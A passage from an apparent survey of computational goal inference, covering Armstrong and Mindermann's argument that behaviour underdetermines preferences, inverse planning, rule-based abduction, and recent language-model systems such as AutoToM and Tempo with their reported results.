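3. It removed the smallest set of strict rules that made the rest consistent with those examples.
4. It learned weights for the rules that could have exceptions.

The copied rule that a player stays put after a failed capture was rejected because players who had escaped kept running. Successful and failed captures therefore differed in whether the opponent stayed put, so the program returned keeping the opponent in place as the goal of capturing.

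The program inferred a sensible goal without being told what it was. But someone had to label the failures, which is hard without already knowing what the players were trying to achieve. The method also can't distinguish a goal from a side effect. If successful trips to the dentist always hurt and unsuccessful ones never do, pain is part of the difference between them, so the method could return it as one of the patient's goals. Comparing successes with failures also doesn't reveal that stopping an opponent is only a subgoal of winning.

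The games contained 13 successful captures and 65 failed ones, so a program that ignored failures would have missed most of what the players were trying to do. Including failures may also help the program recognise successes. It found 16 of the 18 successful captures and freeings with failures included and 14 without, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a goal

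All these programs assume something about how people choose actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no program can avoid such an assumption. They describe a person using a *reward function*, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

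In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals, depending on whose hand she believes is better.

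Watching Alice in other games would seem to help. But Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and prove that any reward function still fits if the observer may choose any planner. Ann's behaviour, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

| What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To pass | Fairly sensibly, with some human biases |
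| To fail | As she would if she wanted the opposite |
| Nothing | She does what she does regardless of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the most rewarding action immediately available |

A machine that acts for Ann on the wrong description may do at least half as badly, judged by her real goals, as it could.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any description of Ann must contain enough information to generate her behaviour. The third and fourth contain this and almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The second only adds two minus signs to the first, one for the goal and one for the planner, so it is about as simple.

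These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. Someone could design a language that gives the right answer a one-character name, but only if they already knew the answer. Taking running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, plausibly, that the sensible description is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how people go wrong. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so a description of Ann's mistakes includes choices that her behaviour doesn't settle. The argument doesn't depend on the full conjecture, since a tie between wanting to pass and wanting to fail is already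 a problem.

### Replies that rely on assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann still consider it possible to infer goals. People do it constantly and often agree on what someone's goals are, although the same theorem applies to them. They must therefore share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A machine needs some of the same assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because observation alone can't establish them.

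Inverse planning already assumes that people are better than random at getting what they want, which few would dispute. Researchers build this in by requiring β to be positive. They need the requirement because reversing the sign of both β and the costs leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so a person who reliably pursues a goal would look identical to one who has the opposite goal and reliably acts against it.

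The assumption that mistakes are random is much easier to dispute. If Ann puts off revision every evening because she always gives tonight's pleasures more weight than next month's exam, a program that expects random errors will eventually infer that she doesn't care about passing. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues responded by modelling specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also assume a specific source of mistakes, limited search. Each of these assumptions can improve the inference if it is true of the person, and lead to wrong conclusions if it isn't.

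An observer could also try to infer Alice's goal from her brain. If the observer could see that her decision used only the cards, it would be clear that she wanted the money. But the observer would have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards, and nobody can yet identify such representations. The theorem still applies if the observer asks her, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind.

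Another response is to keep several possible answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this by working with a set of feasible reward functions. This approach can also make a machine safer. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) compares robots that plan around another agent's most likely aim with robots that weigh every possible aim by its probability. At an intersection, the robot that relied on a single best guess moved too confidently, and sometimes both agents entered at once and had to brake. The robot that accounted for its uncertainty was safer and more efficient.

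The theorem is a serious obstacle to learning human values from behaviour with no prior assumptions. It matters less for an assistant inferring whether Ann is going to the library, because it starts with a short list of ordinary goals and assigns almost no probability to her wanting to fail. Rule-based abduction depends on the same kind of assumption, through its rules and prior probabilities.

### Compared with rule-based abduction

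For inverse planning, a programmer has to specify the possible goals and actions, what each action does, and how much effort it takes. The planner then computes that a person who wants the gem will fetch a key, whereas for rule-based abduction Gordon had to write a rule for each such connection. Inverse planning is therefore much less work for mazes and streets, where a few kinds of action combine in many ways. It is harder to use for a friendship or an argument, because nobody has a good list of the available actions and the effort they take. *AutoToM* (2025) reduces the work with a program that proposes which beliefs and goals to include in the model, adjusts the choice, and then runs inverse planning.

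Programs can learn parts of both. Observers can estimate β from a person's past choices, and they can also estimate how often people have each goal. In principle, they could estimate the probabilities of etcetera literals from similar data. Sadilek and Kautz's program went further by learning which logical rules to change as well as how much weight to give them.

Both approaches can represent false beliefs, but the Hobbs-Gordon axioms allow for more kinds. Planning models usually treat a belief as a set of probabilities over possible states of the world, such as where an object is. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does this, and uses a language model to estimate how the beliefs change. Such a model can easily represent someone who looks for milk in the wrong cupboard. The rain dancer is harder to represent because he is wrong about what his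 action *does*, and these models normally give the agent and the observer the same account of what actions do. The subgoal rule can represent him because it refers directly to his belief that dancing causes rain.

Abduction has a clearer advantage in handling emotion. Gordon's program can explain a chase by anger and the anger by an attack on a friend. None of the planning models described here includes emotions. A planner can treat hurting the circle as the big triangle's goal, but it can't explain why the triangle has that goal now when it didn't a minute ago.

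Both approaches have difficulty with goals that nobody thought of. Inverse planning divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If Ann is going to a pharmacy next to the library, and the list contains only the library and the café, the program will assign a higher and higher probability to the library as she walks. A partial remedy is to add "something else" to the list. Suppose the library and the café have priors of 0.45 each, "something else" has 0.1, and Ann's route has a likelihood of 0.01 under either named goal and 0.1 under "something else". The probability that she is going somewhere else is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0045 + 0.0045), or about 0.53. This is a reason for the assistant not to rely on its list, but it arises only when her route fits the listed goals badly. The route to the pharmacy fits the library well, so the remedy doesn't help in that case.

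People seem to have a similar fallback. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed adults a cartoon character jumping and sliding from side to side. With balls and boxes on the screen, the movements looked like sorting the balls by colour. When the screen was otherwise empty, people often concluded that the character wanted to make those movements for their own sake, as a dancer does. They drew this conclusion only when the movements seemed deliberate and didn't serve any outside goal efficiently. Inverse planning can explain this pattern. There are so many possible dances that each has a tiny prior probability, which makes an ordinary goal more probable whenever one fits the movements.

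A more ambitious solution is to build goals instead of listing them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a demonstrator's goal as a short computer program, which can include subgoals, the order of steps and constraints on where things go. It evaluates each candidate program by how well a robot planner pursuing that goal would reproduce the demonstration. First-order logic is similarly flexible, because one rule about wanting to attack someone covers every possible victim. But an abductive program can combine only the predicates in its rules, so it cannot infer that someone is going to the pharmacy to buy medicine if no rule mentions buying medicine.

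## Inferring goals with language models

A language model can suggest that Ann is going to the pharmacy to buy medicine even if nobody has listed the pharmacy as a possible goal or written a rule about medicine. Training adjusts the model's billions of numbers until it predicts the next piece of ordinary text well. Much of that text describes people doing things for reasons, so predicting it takes some knowledge of what people usually want when they buy aspirin or open a textbook. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, including ones about what someone is trying to do.

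Suppose Ann spends Tuesday evening in the library with her logic notes and buys a book of past exam papers. A program that runs the Hobbs-Gordon axioms needs these facts in logical notation, and it returns its assumptions along with the goal. A language model can infer directly from the English sentence that Ann probably wants to pass her logic exam. It can also infer goals from logged behaviour, such as a list of actions or screenshots from her laptop. But what it has learned about exams is spread across the same weights as everything else it has learned, so a programmer can't find and edit a rule about studying.

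### How well current models do

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,879 problems of a kind long used to test goal-recognition programs. The models had no worked examples or extra training. Most of the problems involved stacking lettered blocks, and the rest involved delivering packages, moving containers around a dock, or activities on a campus. Each prompt contained the rules of the domain, the starting situation, a list of possible goals (usually between 2 and 20) and some of the agent's actions in order. The model had to give each goal a probability and return the most probable one, or all of them if several tied.

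An answer counted as accurate if it included the true goal. Precision gives less credit for longer answers, so a model that returned four goals, one of them right, scored a quarter. For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues ran a program that uses *landmarks*, which are actions that anyone pursuing a goal must take at some point. Sitting the exam, for example, is a landmark for passing it. The program ranks each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that it has observed. The table gives percentages:

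| | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions | Precision with 10% of actions | Precision with all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45 | 99 | 39 | 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 97 | 28 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 79 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 45 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 25 | 3 | 24 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, was nearly as accurate as the landmark program when given all the actions, and had higher precision. Its 67% accuracy with a tenth of the actions is less impressive than it looks, because it returned almost five goals on average, and five goals chosen at random would include the right one about a third of the time.

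Surprisingly, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, did worse than this small model. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models combine evidence better than others, but the design of the test suggests another explanation. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model could only reason internally before answering. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, not many more than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason internally. GPT-5.4 probably did little reasoning before it answered, so its score may underestimate its ability. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

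The prompt also caused some of the other failures. It didn't mention that actions might be missing, so Qwen sometimes rejected a sequence with gaps as impossible and gave no answer. In one such case, GPT-OSS gave every goal the same probability.

Other mistakes were errors of reasoning. In one problem, GPT-5.4 was given every action and still got the order of a ten-block stack wrong, a mistake that a program simulating the moves would not make. In another, though, it correctly inferred from two visible actions that block P must be on block A, and chose the only goal that included this. GPT-4o gave explanations that contradicted its own answers. In one, it wrote that no goal on the list mentioned a certain block, although several did. In Gordon's abduction program, by contrast, the explanation is the set of assumptions that the program scored, so it can't contradict the program's answer.

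Earlier studies found that language models plan much worse when a problem uses arbitrary names instead of familiar ones. Gusmão and colleagues didn't test goal inference with arbitrary names, so part of GPT-OSS's success may come from having seen similar puzzles in training.

### Scoring the model's suggestions

If a model is good at thinking of goals but bad at combining evidence, a separate procedure can do the combining. *AutoToM* takes a story and a question about someone's mental state, and returns a probability for each answer:

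1. A language model extracts the situation, the actions and anything people said.
2. It proposes the simplest model of the person that could answer the question, using only the latest action.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden part of that model, such as a goal or a belief, and estimates how probable each action would be given those values.
4. The program combines the estimates by Bayes' rule.
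5. If the answer is still uncertain, the program adds another kind of mental state or an earlier action, provided that this reduces the uncertainty enough to justify the extra computation.

In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While Noor is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor then uses to make a cappuccino. *AutoToM* has to infer which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. Its first model made the two answers equally likely, while its enlarged model gave oat milk, the right answer, a probability of 0.9.

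Across five sets of questions about beliefs, goals and other mental states, *AutoToM* with GPT-4o scored 82%, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. The best model that reasoned before answering, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 74%. In a simulated household, a helper that used *AutoToM* to infer another agent's goal sped up that agent's work by 28%. When the helper used GPT-4o alone, the gain was 7%, about the same as with goals chosen at random.

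These comparisons date from 2025, when there were already signs that better models need the procedure less. When people judged the goal of a figure moving around a fully visible grid, the reasoning model o3-mini-high matched their judgments slightly better by itself than *AutoToM* did, with a correlation of 0.97 against 0.93. When the figure could see only part of the grid, *AutoToM* matched people's judgments of what it wanted much better, with a correlation of 0.88 against 0.52. The procedure is also limited by the accuracy of the language model's probabilities, because Bayes' rule combines them correctly but doesn't fix errors in them.

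Other systems apply the same idea to goals that nobody has listed. In an example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Carol has to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday without knowing what Alice likes. The model generates 20 hypotheses about Alice's preferences and updates their probabilities as she acts.

The robot in Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, helps someone cook without knowing the dish. The cook gives a vague preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and takes a first step. A language model summarises what has happened so far and lists plausible dishes with scores. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely dishes. It can also ask a question, which it does when

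```
H  >  C × log n          where  H = − Σ p(g) log p(g)
```

Here n is the number of plausible dishes, p(g) is the probability of dish g, and C is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. H is the robot's uncertainty, which is at most log n, so the robot asks when H is more than a fraction C of its maximum. With two dishes at 50% each, H is at its maximum, while at 90% and 10% it is 47% of the maximum. If C is 0.6, the robot asks only in the first case. It picks the question whose answers should reduce H the most, so it might ask "warm or chilled?" to decide between oatmeal and a parfait.

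Ghose and colleagues tested this on 967 simulated meals:

| | Top guess right (% of steps) | Right dish in top three (% of steps) | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4 | 87.3 | 13.1 |
| Large language model alone | 45.4 | 74.9 | 11.4 |
| Earlier Bayesian method, using dialogue only | 56.7 | 89.8 | 13.4 |
| New method without questions | 57.5 | 98.1 | 4.9 |
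| New method with questions, small model | 75.2 | 98.8 | 4.1 |
| New method with questions, large model | 78.9 | 98.9 | 3.1 |

Without questions, the added structure greatly reduced unnecessary steps but barely improved the top guess. The top guess improved when the robot could ask questions, and it needed only about two per meal. This makes sense because if a cook's actions fit both oatmeal and a parfait, inference alone can't tell which one the cook is making. However, the simulated cooks never made mistakes, and the only tests with real people were three meals with members of the research group.

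### Putting goals into a formal notation

A language model can also translate what people say into a formal notation and leave the inference to another program. If Ann texts a friend that she has to reach the library before it closes, the model might turn this into a location and a deadline in a planner's notation. The planner then calculates which actions fit the goal. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses language in this way to build a model of an agent for a given situation. Using a planner avoids errors like the one with the ten-block stack, but if the translation is wrong, the planner will reason correctly about a goal Ann doesn't have.

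In *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026) use translation to check whether goals are compatible. In their example, a production scheduler's goal is to run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that draws 92% of a factory's peak electrical load. An energy manager's goal is to keep the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. Claude Opus 4.8 translated both sentences into a fixed vocabulary of goals, strategies, requirements and context. Ordinary code then compared the times and limits, found that the batch would exceed the cap by 12 percentage points, and suggested waiting until 17:00. Markaj and colleagues tried only this scenario and didn't compare the system with Claude alone, so the test doesn't establish any gain. They also tested only stated goals and left inferring intentions from behaviour to later work.

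Goals can also be programs. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games by hand into a language adapted from a planner's notation. A simple game might look like this:

```
count each time that:
    the player holds a ball,
    then the ball is in the air,
    then the ball is in the bin
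score = the count
```

The program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. It can therefore represent partial success, such as getting three balls out of five into the bin. The Hobbs-Gordon definitions of success and failure don't measure partial success. The games also show why a fixed list of goals will always be incomplete. Half of the 126 kinds of expression that Davidson and colleagues counted in the programs appeared only once.

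Davidson and colleagues used these programs to generate new goals, not to infer people's existing ones. Judges rated the generated games that resembled human-made games about as highly as the human-made games themselves. To use the programs for inference, a system could run many of them on a record of Ann's behaviour and see which gave high scores. It would also need a way to rule out contrived goals, such as a program that rewards exactly what Ann did. Nobody has yet measured whether a language model infers goals better when it writes them as such programs.

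A lighter form of structure is a vocabulary for organising the model's output. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) define one for beliefs, desires, intentions, plans and the links between them in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. An ontology here is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. They designed theirs to answer 18 questions, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when a mental state began and ended. For Ann, it could record that her belief about the exam date motivated her desire to pass, and that her intention to study lasts until the exam.

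Zuppiroli and colleagues gave language models this vocabulary and a collection of to-do tasks, then examined whether the vocabulary helped the models detect contradictions, describe mental states coherently and answer the 18 questions. These tests measure consistency, but a consistent description of Ann's goals can still be wrong.

Agiollo and Omicini point out that many agents built on language models already have something similar to beliefs, namely a text description of the world that the model uses to choose its next action. They recommend treating this text explicitly as beliefs, which may make large systems easier to engineer but won't necessarily make the agents better at recognising what people want.

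### What someone is doing and what they want overall

Most of these systems infer a goal that someone could achieve in an afternoon. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's life goals from their everyday computer use. Fourteen people, most of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, let a program called Tempo take screenshots on their laptops for a week. They also answered 12 questions about their roles, routines and concerns, but no question asked them to list their goals.

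Tempo used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to describe a person's behavior at four levels. For example, messaging a friend about football, searching for a player's retirement and reading his biography are three *operations*. Together they form one *action*, following up on the conversation. Tempo groups actions into *activities*, which recur over several days, and activities into *strivings*, a psychologist's term for pursuits that continue across many parts of a person's life.

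The higher levels require much more interpretation. When the first author tried Tempo, it grouped watching classical music, ordering food, following election news and looking up health-monitoring services into the activity of managing homesickness. It then combined this with research into monitoring the family's health and inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad. This may well be right, but another person could listen to the same music and order the same food without being homesick. The hierarchy resembles a chain of subgoals, except that Tempo also groups actions because they are similar or happen close together.

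At the end of the week, participants rated each striving without knowing which version of the system had produced it. They rated 80% of the full system's strivings positively for accuracy, compared with 79% for a version without the questionnaire answers and 79% for one that also skipped the intermediate levels. The added structure therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, but it did affect other ratings. With the questionnaire answers, participants said 87% of strivings captured something that mattered to them, up from 73%. The hierarchy produced a shorter list that, as a whole, better represented their aims.

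The 80% also measures whether people recognised themselves, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as uniquely true of themselves (the Barnum effect), and Sapkota and colleagues saw several participants accept strivings without checking the evidence. Some participants also changed their behaviour because they were being watched. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so Tempo may have been describing the people they wanted to be.

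Participants could reword, merge or remove strivings and activities, move an activity to a different striving, and remove single actions. Sapkota and colleagues describe these corrections but don't report how often people made each kind. In their fullest example, Tempo interpreted the first author's messages about ethics paperwork and paper coordination as an effort to build a professional network. The author removed that activity, and Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings into one. Participants also found strivings that relied too heavily on their questionnaire answers, including one about a career change that the person wasn't making. Some could tell that a striving was wrong but didn't know what should replace it, and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives.

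A correct description of what someone is doing therefore doesn't establish what they want overall. Tempo correctly recorded that the author was sending messages about paperwork but was wrong about why. An assistant could safely help with the paperwork based on that record, but it should check the inferred reason before suggesting networking events.

### Whether handwritten theories are still necessary

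The best argument for relying on language models alone is that they cover far more of life than any set of rules. Gordon needed 252 rules for a hundred questions about triangles, and those rules contain nothing about ethics paperwork or homesickness. Tests support this argument. GPT-OSS nearly matched a specialised program without any instructions on how to recognise goals, and Tempo's strivings were about as accurate without the hierarchy as with it. *AutoToM* had the largest gain in accuracy from structure alone, but it used a model from 2024.

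Explicit goals have other advantages, though the tests support these less firmly. For example, people can inspect the goals. In Sapkota and colleagues' study, 93% of participants said they could understand why Tempo had generated each goal when they saw the hierarchy, compared with 43% when they saw only screenshots. But the two displays contained different strivings, so the goals themselves may explain some of the difference.

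People can also correct an explicit goal, and Tempo's code prevents later inferences from overwriting a correction. But each participant had only one editing session, so the study couldn't test whether corrections make later inferences more accurate. Ghose and colleagues' simulations provide better evidence that people's input helps, since the answers to a couple of questions improved the robot's top guess more than all its planning did.

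The evidence on consistency is weakest, because Markaj and colleagues checked only one pair of goals. Claude could probably have determined without fixed code that 92% is more than 80%. Fixed code should be more useful when there are hundreds of goals, because it compares every pair the same way each time, but nobody has compared it with Claude at that scale.

None of these results directly supports the Hobbs-Gordon axioms. The hybrid systems use explicit goals, beliefs and plans, but they leave most of the knowledge about causes to the language model, and none of the studies gave a model the definitions of trying, success or failure. The axioms do suggest changing a consistency checker for people's goals so that it reports a conflict but keeps both goals on record. In a factory, someone has to resolve a conflict before the batch runs, but a person can have conflicting goals. For example,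 Ann can want to pass logic and also want to go out the night before the exam.
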